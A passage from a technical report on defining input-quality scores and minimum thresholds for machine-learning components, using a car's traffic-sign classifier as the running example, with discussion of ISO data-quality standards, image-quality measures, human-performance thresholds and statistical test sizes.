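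The list covers systematic or recurring disturbances. It leaves out corner cases such as reflections that produce a ghost of an object, so a camera could be within limits on all 30 factors and still deliver a misleading image. Test methods are still developing. UK-based TechWorks' *Report on noise factor analysis* (2026) reviews existing standards for testing car sensors and describes new laboratory methods for testing noise factors.

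### Combining several measures

A single q has to combine several of these measures, and averaging them is risky. ETSI's "integrity score" is an average of the scores for completeness, accuracy and consistency, with weights that users can adjust. Suppose the sign classifier's q were a plain average of sharpness, brightness and freshness, each scored from 0 to 1. A sharp, bright image that is ten seconds old might score 1, 1 and 0. Its q would be 0.67, above the minimum of 0.6, even though the car had already passed the sign.

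Taking the lowest score or setting a separate minimum for each measure avoids this. Both methods reject more inputs but still miss cases where several mild problems together cause an error. Engineers can look for these cases by testing images that are only just acceptable on several measures at once.

### What the ISO standards define

A buyer might look to a standard for both the measures and the minimum values. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) have jointly published several on data quality. ISO/IEC 25012 (ISO, 2008) lists fifteen characteristics of data quality and sorts them by whether they belong to the data, the computer system that holds the data, or both. Completeness and accuracy belong to the data, while availability belongs to the system. Timeliness appears as "currentness", which Cooper describes as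 the degree to which data are "of the right age" for a specific context of use.

This standard applies only in part to images from a camera in a moving car. ISO excludes data from embedded devices and real-time sensors unless someone keeps the data for further processing or historical purposes. The standard could therefore cover images that the car stores for a later investigation, but not those it uses once and discards.

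The companion standard, ISO/IEC 25024, provides measures for each characteristic. According to its summary (ISO, 2015), the standard does not define ranges of values for rating the results, because these depend on the system and its users' needs. A company can use the standard to calculate that its data are 80% complete, but has to decide for itself whether 80% is enough.

ISO/IEC 5259-2 (ISO, 2024), a standard for machine learning, builds on both earlier standards. It keeps all fifteen characteristics except confidentiality and adds nine, including balance, diversity and representativeness. Most of the additions suit a collection of data better than a single input. According to ISO, the standard covers images, text and audio as well as databases. Its table of contents lists measures and guidance on reporting, but no section on minimum values.

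The standards reasonably set no minimum values, since no single figure would suit fraud monitors, pumps and traffic signs. They offer a checklist and a common vocabulary, but the terms are not always used consistently. ISO/IEC 5259-2 lists currentness and timeliness as separate characteristics, while ETSI attributes a definition of "timeliness" to ISO/IEC 25012, which uses the word "currentness" instead. A contract should therefore include the formula for each quality measure as well as its name.

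### Cause, signal or effect

Engineers can measure the cause of an input problem, its effect on the signal, or its expected effect on the model. With fog, they could measure the visibility in metres, the loss of contrast in the image, or the probable rise in the model's errors.

Received power is so useful for radio because its unit is defined independently of the component. Measuring the cause of poor input has the same advantage, so a visibility figure keeps its meaning when the network changes. But the car needs a way to detect each cause, and a cause that nobody listed goes unnoticed. The amount of harm also depends on the scene. With a visibility of 100 metres, a sign 10 metres away may be easy to read while one at 50 metres is faint.

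A measure of the signal, such as contrast or sharpness, needs only the image. It responds to fog, dirt and poor focus without having to distinguish between them. But it can also give a low score because of the scene rather than any damage to the image, as with the blank wall. Measures from photography can also be wrong for the task. *Soft Prototyping Camera Designs for Car Detection* (2019) used simulated cameras and found that the best designs for detecting cars did not follow from the measures used for consumer photographs. It recommends measures specific to the task.

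The expected effect on the model is closest to what the guarantee needs. To estimate it, developers damage many images, record how models respond, and train software to predict the response from the image alone. The score depends on the models they used, which could tie the buyer to one supplier. For the sign classifier, it would be sensible for the operating conditions to limit causes such as visibility, and for q to measure the signal or the effect.

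### With and without the undamaged original

A full-reference measure compares a damaged image with the undamaged original. The simplest common one is the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR). For pixel values from 0 to 255 it is

PSNR = 10 × log₁₀(255² / mean squared difference between the two images)

If the mean squared difference is 65, the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) is about 30 decibels. PSNR can mislead even in the laboratory, because shifting a detailed picture sideways by one pixel lowers its PSNR sharply but leaves every sign as readable as before. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares local patterns of brightness, contrast and structure instead of single pixels, and newer measures such as DISTS compare features extracted by a neural network.

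A full-reference measure requires the original image. In the laboratory, the tester has that image and adds the fog with software, but a car on a foggy road has only the foggy image, so it cannot compute the measure.

A no-reference measure uses only the received image, so it works in both places. However, it has to estimate how much of what it detects is damage without an undamaged image to compare against. Many such measures are themselves trained networks and can go wrong on unfamiliar images, just as the sign classifier can.

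This affects how the requirement should be worded. If it defines q by a full-reference measure, the car's gate has to use a different measure, so the buyer also needs the separate limit on errors among accepted inputs. If it defines q as the no-reference score, the laboratory and the car apply the same condition, and the test error rates already include the images that the measure scores wrongly. Full-reference measures are still useful during development, for example to check whether the no-reference score falls steadily as a tester adds damage.

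### Image quality for machines

Most image-quality measures are designed to predict what people think of a picture. Wang, Zhang and Lin (2025), in *Image Quality Assessment for Machines*, tested how well such measures predict the performance of vision models. They started with 10,000 images and made 250 damaged versions of each, 2.5 million in all. They used ten types of damage, including blur, fog, darkness and compression, at five levels of severity. Some versions are damaged equally everywhere, and others are damaged more on the main object or the background.

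They then ran 40 models that classify images, 20 that detect objects and 15 that outline each object pixel by pixel (instance segmentation), and derived the quality labels from the models' responses. In classification, the consistency score of a damaged image is the share of models that give the same answer as for the original, and the accuracy score is the share that give the correct answer. Models with better benchmark results count for more. If all 40 models counted equally, and 30 kept their answer and 24 were right, the scores would be 0.75 and 0.6. For the other two tasks, the scores also depend on whether the models find objects in the right place. A composite score combines consistency and accuracy.

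Wang and colleagues compared existing measures with these labels by rank correlation, which is 1 when a measure puts the images in the same order as the labels and about 0 when the two orders are unrelated. They also trained their own no-reference measure, RA-MIQA, which takes account of where in the image the damage lies. The results for the composite score include:

| Measure | Needs the original | Classification | Detection | Segmentation |
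|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSNR | Yes | 0.24 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| SSIM | Yes | 0.30 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| DISTS | Yes | 0.39 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| MANIQA | No | 0.34 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| RA-MIQA | No | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.82 |

DISTS was the best of the seven measures designed for human viewers in every task, but it fell far short of RA-MIQA, even though DISTS had access to the original image. Such measures can be badly misleading for individual images. One image had an SSIM of only 0.315, yet almost all the classifiers still recognised it. Another had a high SSIM of 0.811 because its background was clean, but the damage was on the object and the detectors' score was 0.046.

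The comparison somewhat favours RA-MIQA. Its test images came from different originals than its training images, but the types of damage and the models used to produce the labels were the same. The older measures had no such training. An ordinary network trained on the same labels reached 0.60 in classification, so much of the improvement came from learning from machine responses, and less from the new design.

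The accuracy score is a more relevant label than the consistency score because a conditional guarantee concerns correct answers. However, RA-MIQA predicted accuracy less well than consistency, with rank correlations of 0.66 against 0.77 in classification and 0.74 against 0.85 in detection. Wang and colleagues explain that accuracy also reflects mistakes the models make on undamaged images. Kläs attributes this kind of error to model fit, and a measure of damage cannot be expected to predict it.

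RA-MIQA was also less accurate for some kinds of damage. In classification, its correlation was 0.74 when the damage was uniform and 0.62 when it was mostly in the background, where it affects the models indirectly by removing context. Among types of damage, the correlation for classification was lowest for contrast changes, at 0.62, compared with 0.77 for pixelation. For detection it was lowest for fog, at 0.66, compared with 0.89 for pixelation. All the trained measures did worse on slight damage than on severe damage, because models react less predictably to small changes. This is a problem for a guarantee because images just above the minimum level will often have only moderate damage.

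A measure with a correlation of 0.70 can still be used as q. If testers count the errors in each quality band, the limits can hold even when the measure orders the images imperfectly. However, each band then mixes easy and difficult images. Some good images fall below the minimum unnecessarily, and the error rate within a band can change when the mixture changes.

### Moving a measure to another model

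A measure learned from one task can fail on another. When Wang and colleagues trained RA-MIQA on classification and applied it to detection, its rank correlation was 0.54, compared with 0.81 for the version trained on detection. The version trained on detection reached only 0.46 on classification, but it reached 0.81 on segmentation, which, like detection, depends on fine detail and exact position.

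The prospects are better within one task, because the same images tend to be difficult for different models. Wang and colleagues split the models at random into groups of 80% and 20%, built quality labels from each group separately, and compared the two sets. In classification, the average rank correlation over 100 such splits was 0.87 for consistency and 0.91 for accuracy. In the other tasks, it was between 0.94 and 0.96.

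That is encouraging for a buyer who wants to keep q when the supplier replaces the network, but it isn't conclusive. The smaller group in classification still had eight models, and averaging over eight hides the peculiarities of each. A single new network would probably agree less well, especially if its developers had trained it on fog or blur that was absent from the older networks' training data. The experiment also used artificial damage.

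Even if the same images are difficult for the new network, its error rate at a given score can differ. Suppose the old sign classifier makes at most 1% errors when q is at least 0.6, but the new one does so only when q is at least 0.7. The measure still ranks the images correctly, but the old minimum no longer guarantees the 1% limit. Engineers therefore need to count the new network's errors in every quality band before they reuse the minimum. Drift can make the same check necessary for a network that hasn't changed.

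## Finding the minimum level

To find the minimum level, testers measure the network's error rate in each band of the quality score q. They rarely have enough naturally poor images for this, so they usually make some. They take clear images with known correct answers, degrade them with software in many small steps, and compute q for every version. Then they run the network on all the versions and count the errors in each band. The minimum level is the lowest q above which every band's error rate is within the limit.

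Suppose the band counts for the sign classifier came from such a test. It misread 4% of the images with q from 0.6 to 0.7, so a minimum of 0.6 fails the 1% limit. From 0.7 to 0.8 it misread 9 of 1,500, or 0.6%, but the 95% upper confidence bound on the true error rate is about 1.04%, which is still above the limit. The engineers can therefore only justify a minimum of 0.8. If they tested 3,000 images in that band and found 18 errors, the error rate would still be 0.6%, but the upper bound would fall to 0.89% and they could lower the minimum to 0.7 without changing the network.

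### Three grounds for a threshold

A minimum level can rest on what the system's safety needs, what the model achieves, or what people manage.

Safety requirements usually set an error limit, from which the minimum quality level has to be derived. Wayman (2021) quotes a US rule on electronic prescriptions for controlled drugs, under which a biometric check may wrongly match at most one impostor in a thousand. The rule sets no limit on how often the check may reject the right person, which makes sense if a false match could release drugs to a stranger while a false rejection mostly causes delay. The rule also doesn't specify how clear a fingerprint has to be, so the supplier has to work that out from its own product's error curve.

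The minimum is best set using both safety and the curve. Safety requirements determine the error limit, and the curve is used to convert that limit into a value of q. A supplier who used only the curve might put the minimum where errors start to climb steeply, whatever the error rate is at that point. That minimum would describe the model well but give the buyer no reason to think the system is safe, and it would move whenever the developers retrained the network.

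Human performance gives a minimum level that doesn't depend on the model. This level is attractive when a component takes over a task from people, because a driver who can easily read a sign will expect the car to read it too. It is also useful when nobody can derive an error limit from the rest of the system. However, it has no direct connection to harm. A car that misreads a speed limit in fog still drives at the wrong speed, even if people would misread the sign too.

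### Using people as the standard

Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, turned human performance into requirements that software can check. They needed a measure of damage that works for many kinds of image change. The settings of the software that makes the changes are unsuitable, because the same increase in brightness can reveal a car in a dark picture and hide one in a bright picture. They therefore defined the visual change Δv between an original image x and its changed version x′:

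Δv = 0 if people cannot see the change, or if it improves the image

Δv = 1 − VIF(x, x′) otherwise

VIF (visual information fidelity) estimates how much of the visual information in the original remains in the changed version. Δv runs from 0 for no loss to 1 for total loss, so unlike q, it increases as quality falls.

There are two types of requirement. Correctness-preservation concerns right answers:

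accuracy on changed images with Δv ≤ t_c must be at least the accuracy on the originals

Prediction-preservation concerns stable answers. It uses the share of changed images for which the network gives the same answer as for the original:

agreement on changed images with Δv ≤ t_p must be at least the agreement on barely changed images

The thresholds t_c and t_p are the largest visual changes that leave human performance unaffected. Testers can check prediction-preservation without labelled data, but a network that makes the same mistake before and after a change also passes.

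To choose the image changes, Hu and colleagues started from a checklist of hazards in computer vision and kept 954 of its 1,470 entries. Two software libraries offered 50 image changes. Of these, 45 matched a hazard, and 31 of those 45 could be varied continuously. They kept one change per hazard, which left eight: frost, defocus blur, Gaussian noise, JPEG compression, colour jitter, and changes to brightness, contrast and colour balance (RGB).

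About 2,000 people then took part online. Each picture appeared for 200 milliseconds, and the participant chose between "car" and "not car". Nobody saw two versions of the same picture. For each of the eight changes there were 1,000 pairs of original and changed images, and five people judged every image, which gave 80,000 predictions in all. Hu and colleagues sorted the pairs by Δv, smoothed the results, and used a statistical test to find where human performance fell significantly. Some of the thresholds were:

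| Change | t_c (correct answers) | t_p (stable answers) |
|---|---|---|
| Defocus blur | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| JPEG compression | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Brightness | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Frost | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| Contrast | 0.77 | 0.28 |
| Colour jitter | 0.48 | 0.48 |

People tolerated a great deal of damage when they only had to spot a car, though they tolerated far more of some kinds than others. A visual change (Δv) of 0.6 is harmless if it comes from blur but too large if it comes from colour jitter, so a single threshold won't work for every kind of damage. The thresholds also depend on the images. On a second set with much lower resolution, the limit for JPEG compression was 0.60 instead of 0.94. The thresholds varied less within one set, where two random selections of 60% of the images gave much the same curves as the full data.

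The statistical test is less likely to detect a small drop in human accuracy when there are few participants, so a small experiment tends to give a wider tolerated range than a large one. A buyer could avoid this by deciding in advance how large a drop matters, for example two percentage points.

### Compliance not shown

Hu and colleagues tested 13 image classifiers against these requirements. One was ResNet50, a widely used network, which they tested on Gaussian noise with 200 random batches of 50 images. Its accuracy on the changed images was 0.0045 lower than on the originals, with a standard deviation of 0.0061 for that difference. To show with 95% confidence that noise causes no loss, the upper end of the estimate has to be zero or less:

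0.0045 + 1.645 × 0.0061 = 0.0145

This is above zero, so the test does not show that ResNet50 complies. It doesn't show a violation either, because the lower end is below zero, at 0.0045 − 0.0100 = −0.0055. The data are compatible with a loss of more than one percentage point or a slight gain. Hu and colleagues conclude that ResNet50 does not satisfy the requirement, which is stronger than these figures support.

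None of the 13 classifiers demonstrated compliance. A network that did exactly as well on noisy images as on clear ones would still fail the test about 95% of the time, and it would have to do better on the noisy images to have a good chance of passing. Permitting a small loss would make the requirement more practical. With an allowance of two percentage points, ResNet50 would have passed, since 0.0145 is less than 0.02.

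Comparing results with those on the original images also doesn't limit the error rate itself. ResNet50 misjudged about 0.5% of the originals and 0.9% of the noisy images, so its errors nearly doubled, yet a buyer with a limit of 1% might have been satisfied. On the other hand, a network that gets two thirds of the originals wrong meets the requirement if it does no worse on changed images. Hu and colleagues illustrate the definition with such a case, using three photographs. A conditional guarantee would also need an absolute error limit.

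The requirement compares averages over the whole tolerated range, so good results on slightly damaged images can hide many errors close to the threshold. The averages also depend on how testers choose the damage strengths. A car cannot compute Δv on the road because it is a full-reference measure, but engineers could still use the human thresholds in the laboratory to find the corresponding values of a no-reference q.

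### Human accuracy over the whole range

A follow-up, *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance* (Shen, Hu and colleagues, 2024), dealt with the averaging by plotting the entire curve. In its experiments, 7,718 participants sorted pictures with 14 kinds of damage into 16 categories. For every kind, human accuracy fell slowly at first as the damage increased, then much faster after a turning point. That turning point is a natural candidate for a minimum level based on human performance.

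The study also found that the usual way of making test images leaves gaps in the range of quality. ImageNet-C, a standard collection of artificially damaged pictures, uses five fixed strengths for each kind of damage. Shen and colleagues divided the range of Δv into 40 equal parts and counted a part as covered if it contained at least 20 images. ImageNet-C covered only 33% of the range for motion blur, and for Gaussian noise it contained almost nothing below 0.5. Images made with randomly chosen strengths covered 97% of the range for motion blur and 87% for Gaussian noise. Testers who use a few preset strengths may therefore have no data near the minimum they want to set. It is better to check how the images are distributed on the quality measure itself and add more where there are gaps.

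None of the 21 networks in the study matched human accuracy over the whole range, and the gap was largest for blur. With Gaussian noise, the three best networks did better than people when Δv was above 0.85, where people could recognise very little. Four different types of noise affected people in much the same way, so one human experiment could serve for all four. The networks' performance depended more on the type of noise. Under heavy damage, most did better with uniform noise than with Gaussian noise, although people can hardly tell the two apart. An engineer can therefore reuse a human threshold across similar kinds of damage but needs to measure the network's error curve separately for each.

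More recent results weaken the case for treating people as the upper limit. In *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025), 19 people and 58 vision models classified pictures with six deliberately strange distortions, such as mosaics made of other pictures. The best models matched or beat the best person on most of the distortions, and were far ahead when stickers or geometric shapes covered the object. This does not directly contradict Shen and colleagues, who looked at average human accuracy, whereas *LAION-C* compared the best model with the best person. *LAION-C* also used different distortions and models, and showed each picture for 2.5 seconds instead of 0.2, and a human threshold surely depends on how long people can look.

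Models and people also made mistakes on different images. Li and colleagues measured the overlap at between 0 and 0.4, on a scale where 0 means no more overlap than chance and 1 means mistakes on exactly the same images. A network that is as accurate as people at some level of damage may therefore still fail to read signs that a driver can read.

### What a stricter minimum costs

Raising the minimum reduces errors among the accepted inputs but rejects more of them. Researchers in face recognition plot this trade-off as an error-versus-discard curve. Schlett, Rathgeb and colleagues (2023), in *Considerations on the Evaluation of Biometric Quality Assessment Algorithms*, describe how to compute one. The tester ranks the images by quality score, discards the worst few, calculates the error rate on the rest, and repeats this with more and more images discarded. For the sign classifier, the earlier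 counts give:

| Minimum q | Rejected | Wrong among accepted | Error rate among accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 245 of 10,000 | 2.45% |
| 0.6 | 10% | 45 of 9,000 | 0.50% |
| 0.7 | 15% | 25 of 8,500 | 0.29% |
| 0.8 | 30% | 16 of 7,000 | 0.23% |
| 0.9 | 60% | 7 of 4,000 | 0.18% |

Raising the minimum from 0.7 to 0.8 would double the rejections and prevent only 9 more errors. It would also break the buyer's condition that at least 85% of images reach the minimum. The carmaker would do better to pay for the larger test that could justify 0.7.

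Two reference lines help to judge such a curve. If q were perfect, the 245 wrong images would have the lowest scores, and rejecting 2.45% of the images would remove every error. If q were random, the error rate would stay at about 2.45% however many images the car rejected. Schlett and colleagues note that the error rate can rise sharply at the far right of the curve, where few comparisons remain and a handful of mistakes makes a high percentage. They advise against judging a quality measure on discard fractions above about 30%, since these do not reflect real operation.

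In a NIST test in August 2025, 1% of comparisons between two photographs of the same person initially failed to match. Discarding the 5% of images that the best quality algorithm scored lowest cut this to 0.30%, according to *Ranked #1 for FATE by NIST*, a page by Daon, the company that made the algorithm. But most of the discarded photographs would probably have matched anyway.

A flat curve means that the quality measure does not predict errors. *Image Quality Assessment of Identity Cards* (2026) tested measures from face recognition on systems that detect forged identity cards, and the curves for overexposure were mostly flat. A minimum for that measure would have rejected cards without making the detectors more accurate.

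The curve also depends on which error the tester counts. NIST shows two high-quality photographs that an algorithm wrongly matched because the women in them are sisters. Better photographs would not have prevented this. A quality score that predicts missed matches well may be useless for predicting false matches. A buyer who sets limits on both errors therefore needs a curve for each.

An error-versus-discard curve is less suitable for choosing the minimum itself. It plots an average over all accepted images, which hides the 4% in the lowest band. Its horizontal axis, the share of images discarded, can also mislead. *State of the Art of Quality Assessment of Facial Images (2022)* points out that a system in use rejects images below a fixed score, not a fixed share of them. A score that rejects 5% of photographs from a well-lit office might reject far more at a dim border post.

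### A threshold for sensor readings

The same procedure works for data other than images. *Faulty Requirements Made Valuable* (Challa, Niu and Johnson, 2020) is an early example. The Greater Cincinnati sewer district's sensors recorded the flow, speed and level of the water every five minutes. A recurrent neural network, a type designed for sequences, predicted the next readings so that engineers could prepare for overflows.

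The quality measure here was stationarity, which means that statistical properties such as the average stay constant over time. Challa and colleagues lowered it by replacing each flow value with a mixture of old and new:

new flow = (2 × previous flow + current flow) / 3

They applied this to stretches of 300 readings in 90 tests and 600 readings in 45 tests, and plotted the change in prediction error against the change in stationarity. Errors generally grew as the data became less stationary.

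Challa and colleagues then compared a network trained on four months of recent data with one trained on two months of older data. For each test, they divided the change in error by the change in stationarity. Most of the ratios for the network trained on recent data were between −1 and 1, while those for the other network were more scattered. They suggest that engineers could use a range like this to trigger human intervention.

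This band has serious gaps as a minimum level. It describes how strongly errors change with quality, so a network with large but steady errors would stay inside it. The limits of −1 and 1 came from looking at the results, not from how large an error the sewer operators could accept. Operators also can't calculate the ratio when a reading arrives, because it requires an undamaged version of the data and the correct prediction. The comparison between the networks is hard to interpret because one had both more data and more recent data. The experiment is still a useful early demonstration that engineers can deliberately damage a data stream and measure the effect on a network.

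### When better quality brings more errors

A single minimum level assumes that errors become rarer, or at least no more frequent, as quality rises. This is not always true. Xing, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Visual Quality Paradox in Multimodal Large Language Models*, tested models that answer questions about pictures, after adding noise, blur, snow or fog. These were three small models, which newer ones have since overtaken. Some of their scores were:

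| Model and test | Clear | Fog | Defocus blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.6, mathematics in pictures | 26.5 | 30.7 | 25.7 |
| LLaVA-v1.6, reading text | 63.8 | 62.7 | 51.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-VL, mathematics in pictures | 61.6 | 61.6 | 56.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-VL, reading text | 77.9 | 73.7 | 54.2 |

Fog improved one model's score in mathematics by about four points, but both models became worse at reading text, a task much closer to reading traffic signs. Qwen, the most accurate of the three on clear images in most tests, lost accuracy in almost every case. Restoration software made images look cleaner but did not reliably make them better inputs. It raised Qwen's score for reading text in motion-blurred images from 61.4 to 70.3, but lowered its mathematics score on noisy images from 57.5 to 50.2.

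Xing and colleagues suggest that mild damage may focus a model on the important parts of a picture. Another possible explanation is that damage makes answers unstable, and some wrong ones become right by luck. In a multiple-choice question with four options, a model that switches at random from a wrong answer to another option has a one-in-three chance of picking the correct one.

Sui, Li and colleagues (2025) give some support to this view in *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models*. They tested 13 models on 849 questions with 19 kinds of damage at five strengths. Mild damage sometimes raised accuracy, but overall 12.0% of answers changed from right to wrong and only 4.8% from wrong to right. Both kinds of change became more common as the damage became stronger. They chose questions whose answers react to damage, so these rates would be lower for ordinary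 questions. The 12.0% matters for a guarantee even when gains elsewhere keep the average steady, because a clearer image would have avoided those errors.

Engineers should look at the raw error rate in every band before they fit a smooth curve to it. Shen and colleagues fitted curves that could only fall as damage increased, which reduces random variation but would also hide a real increase in errors at some higher quality. If a network has such an increase, the minimum has to lie above the affected range, or the requirement has to exclude that range.

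### Combined damage

Most error curves come from images with one kind of damage, but on a wet evening darkness, raindrops and motion blur occur together. Li, Chan and colleagues found, using an obstructed lens and a distorting windscreen, that the results of separate tests cannot simply be added up.

Recent benchmarks have started to include combinations of damage. *SpaceDG* (2026) uses six realistic mixtures, including night photography and a wet lens in motion, each with one main kind of damage and weaker secondary ones. A model that had not been adapted to damaged images answered only 37.0% of the benchmark's questions about spatial relations correctly. *CLEAR* (2026) trained a model on images with a single kind of damage and tested it on images with three kinds applied in sequence. The model scored 65.8 on average, against 63.2 for the comparison model, but did worse on one of the six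 tests. Training on separate kinds of damage seems to help with combinations, though not on every test.

Testing every combination is usually impossible (the crossed camera grids had 80 million cells), but testers can sample combinations at random. *GlobalForge* (2026), a paper on detecting AI-generated pictures, builds chains of one to five steps from seven operations such as compression and resizing, with a random strength for each step. The same operation can occur twice, since people often compress a picture again when they repost it. For the sign classifier, testers could draw chains according to how often the conditions occur together on German roads. This would give a fair estimate of the average error rate but might miss rare, dangerous combinations, so engineers should add the ones they fear most.

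There should also be a separate curve of error rate against q for each important kind of damage and for combinations of them. If images with q of 0.7 have an error rate of 0.5% in fog and 3% with a wet lens in the dark, either the minimum has to come from the worse curve or the requirement needs a different minimum for each condition.

### Artificial and real damage

Artificial fog is cheap and comes in any strength, but the guarantee concerns real fog. Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, compared the two for networks that label every pixel of a street scene. They tested the same networks on artificially damaged images and on photographs taken in bad conditions, and calculated how closely the scores agreed across networks. A correlation of 1 would mean perfect agreement:

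| Artificial damage | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 kinds | All conditions | 0.76 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.87 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.68 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.35 |
| Changed brightness | Night | 0.27 |

Artificial snow was a good stand-in for real snow, even though the two look different to people. Artificial fog was a poor stand-in for real fog, and artificial frost did better than fog. Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that artificial damage is a reliable proxy on average. That may be enough for choosing between networks, but it is weaker evidence for a minimum level. A high correlation means that networks that do well on artificial images also tend to do well on real ones, but their error rates could still be three times as high in real snow as in artificial snow.

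A network may also do well on one type of damage because its training images contained that damage, and then do badly on a type of dirt or glare they did not contain. Li and colleagues found noise, blur and compression much like those in ImageNet-C among the web images used to train modern models. When they trained one model on their own unusual distortions, its accuracy on images covered with stickers rose from 24.6% to 67.4%. If developers draw an error curve using the same damage they used in training, the minimum they read from it will therefore tend to be too low for other types of damage.

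Artificial damage is most useful for finding roughly where the error rate starts to climb. Engineers can then spend their budget for real images on the quality bands around that point. If artificial fog gives an error rate of 0.6% for q between 0.7 and 0.8, and photographs from foggy roads give 2% in the same band, engineers should rely on the result from the photographs and raise the minimum.

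## Supporting the claim by testing

Once engineers have chosen a minimum level, they must show the buyer that the error rate above it is within the limit. They run the classifier on a sample of images that reach the minimum, count the errors, and calculate from that count how high the true error rate could be.

### How many images a test needs

The simplest case is a test with no errors. If the true error rate is p, the classifier gets one image right with probability 1 − p, and n independent images all right with probability

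(1 − p)ⁿ

A classifier with a true error rate of 1% would get 100 images in a row right 37% of the time, so such a run proves little. To claim "at most 1%" with 95% confidence, the tester needs a run so long that a classifier at the limit would manage it at most 5% of the time:

0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 = 298.1

The test therefore needs 299 images. The same calculation for other limits and confidence levels gives:

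| Error limit | Confidence | Images needed if none is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 299 |
| 1% | 99.9% | 688 |
| 0.1% | 95% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% (1 in 10,000) | 95% | 29,956 |

Raising the confidence from 95% to 99.9% only slightly more than doubles the number of test images needed, but a limit a hundred times lower requires a hundred times as many images.

If the classifier makes k errors, the tester asks how often a classifier with error rate p would make k errors or fewer. The upper bound is the value of p at which that probability falls to 5%:

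Σ C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.05, summed over i = 0 to k

C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the n images are wrong. Statisticians call the result the Clopper–Pearson bound. They also call it the exact binomial bound, because it uses the binomial distribution rather than an approximation.

Suppose the classifier misreads 5 of 1,000 images. A classifier with a true error rate of 1% would do at least that well about 6.6% of the time. This is above the 5% threshold, so the test does not support the claim that the error rate is below 1%. The 95% upper confidence bound on the error rate is about 1.05%. If the classifier misreads 10 of 2,000 images, the observed error rate is still 0.5%, but a classifier with a true error rate of 1% would do at least that well only about 1% of the time. The upper bound falls to about 0.85%, so the test supports the claim.

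The smallest possible test is a poor choice for the supplier. A classifier with a true error rate of 0.5%, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of classifying all 299 images correctly. A test of 3,000 images allows up to 20 errors, so the same classifier would have about a 92% chance of passing.

### Testing every quality band

For the traffic-sign classifier, the earlier counts give these bounds:

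| q | Images | Wrong | Error rate | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 to 0.7 | 500 | 20 | 4% | 5.8% |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 1,500 | 9 | 0.6% | 1.04% |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 3,000 | 9 | 0.3% | 0.52% |
| 0.9 to 1 | 4,000 | 7 | 0.18% | 0.33% |
| All from 0.6 | 9,000 | 45 | 0.5% | 0.64% |

A limit on the average needs one test, but a limit on every band needs four, which take 4 × 299 = 1,196 images even if the component makes no errors. Testers would have to collect more images than that because poor ones are rare. Only 5% of the images from the drives fall between 0.6 and 0.7, so testers would have to collect about 6,000 images to find 299 in that band, and 60,000 to find 3,000. Testing all 252 cells in the grid of camera conditions described earlier would take at least 75,348 images, even if the component read every one correctly.

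The supplier's risk also grows with the number of bands. If the true error rate is 0.5% in every band and the test uses 3,000 images per band, the classifier passes any one band 92% of the time but all four only about 71% of the time.

The buyer's risk does not grow in the same way, because a classifier that breaks the limit in one band can pass the whole test only by passing that band by luck, which happens at most 5% of the time. A supplier who wants 95% confidence that all four published bounds are true can calculate each bound at 98.75% confidence, which raises the minimum from 299 to 437 images per band.

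### Why the threshold needs its own data

The binomial bound assumes that the engineers decided what to test before they saw the results. If they use the same images to choose the minimum level and to test it, the stated confidence is not valid. In the extreme case, they could set the minimum just above the highest-scoring image that the classifier misread, and even a bad classifier would then show no errors above that level.

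Milder versions of this mistake are easy to make by accident. Suppose engineers try ten versions of q, each with its own minimum, and the true error rate on inputs that meet the minimum is just over 1% for all ten. Each version has nearly a 5% chance of passing the test by luck. If the ten results were independent, at least one version would pass about 40% of the time, and the engineers would report it with "95% confidence". Results on the same images are not independent, so the real chance would be lower than 40%, but it could still be well above 5%.

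The usual remedy is to choose the minimum on one set of images and test it on another. If the bands are fixed in advance, the engineers can instead use a single set. They test the highest band first, then the next one down, and stop at the first failure. They would promise too much only if the first bad band they reached passed its test, and the chance of that is at most 5%. For the sign classifier, they would stop at the third band, which gives the same minimum of 0.8 as before.

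They can't add another 1,500 images to the failed band and recalculate without accounting for the first test, because that gives the classifier a second chance to pass by luck. The test of 3,000 images that could lower the minimum to 0.7 has to use entirely new images or be part of the original plan.

### Video frames and altered copies

The formula multiplies probabilities, which is valid only if the images are independent, meaning that an error on one doesn't make an error on another more likely. Video frames are not independent. A camera that takes 30 frames a second and has a sign in view for two seconds produces 60 nearly identical images. If a sticker causes the classifier to misread the first, it will probably misread most of the others.

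Suppose a tester has 300 frames showing five signs, and the classifier reads every frame correctly. If it always reads either all the frames of a sign correctly or none of them, the test contains only five independent results. Five successes support an error limit of 45%, whereas 300 independent successes would support a limit of 1%.

Usually the frames agree only in part. Survey statisticians estimate the equivalent number of independent results as

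n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

where m is the number of images per sign and r is the correlation between errors on images of the same sign. With 9,000 frames from 150 signs, m is 60. If r is 0.5, the frames are worth about 295 independent images, which is slightly too few for a limit of 1% even without an error.

Artificially damaged copies cause the same problem. A tester who adds 50 strengths of fog to each of 100 photographs has 5,000 images but only 100 scenes. The copies are useful for testing how the classifier reacts to fog but reveal little about unusual signs, and in the worst case a perfect score supports a limit of only about 3%.

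The simplest solution is to pick one image of each sign at random. Even then, signs from one drive share the same weather and camera, so a cautious tester would take signs from many drives, or treat each drive as one unit when calculating the uncertainty.

### Can test images be representative?

A test supports a claim only about the population of images the testers sampled. Suppose the classifier errs on 0.4% of daytime images and 4% of night images in some quality band. If 5% of the test images are night images, the measured error rate will be about 0.58%. If 20% of the images in real use are night images, the true rate is 1.12%, above the limit. A larger test with the same mix would make the estimate more precise without correcting this error.

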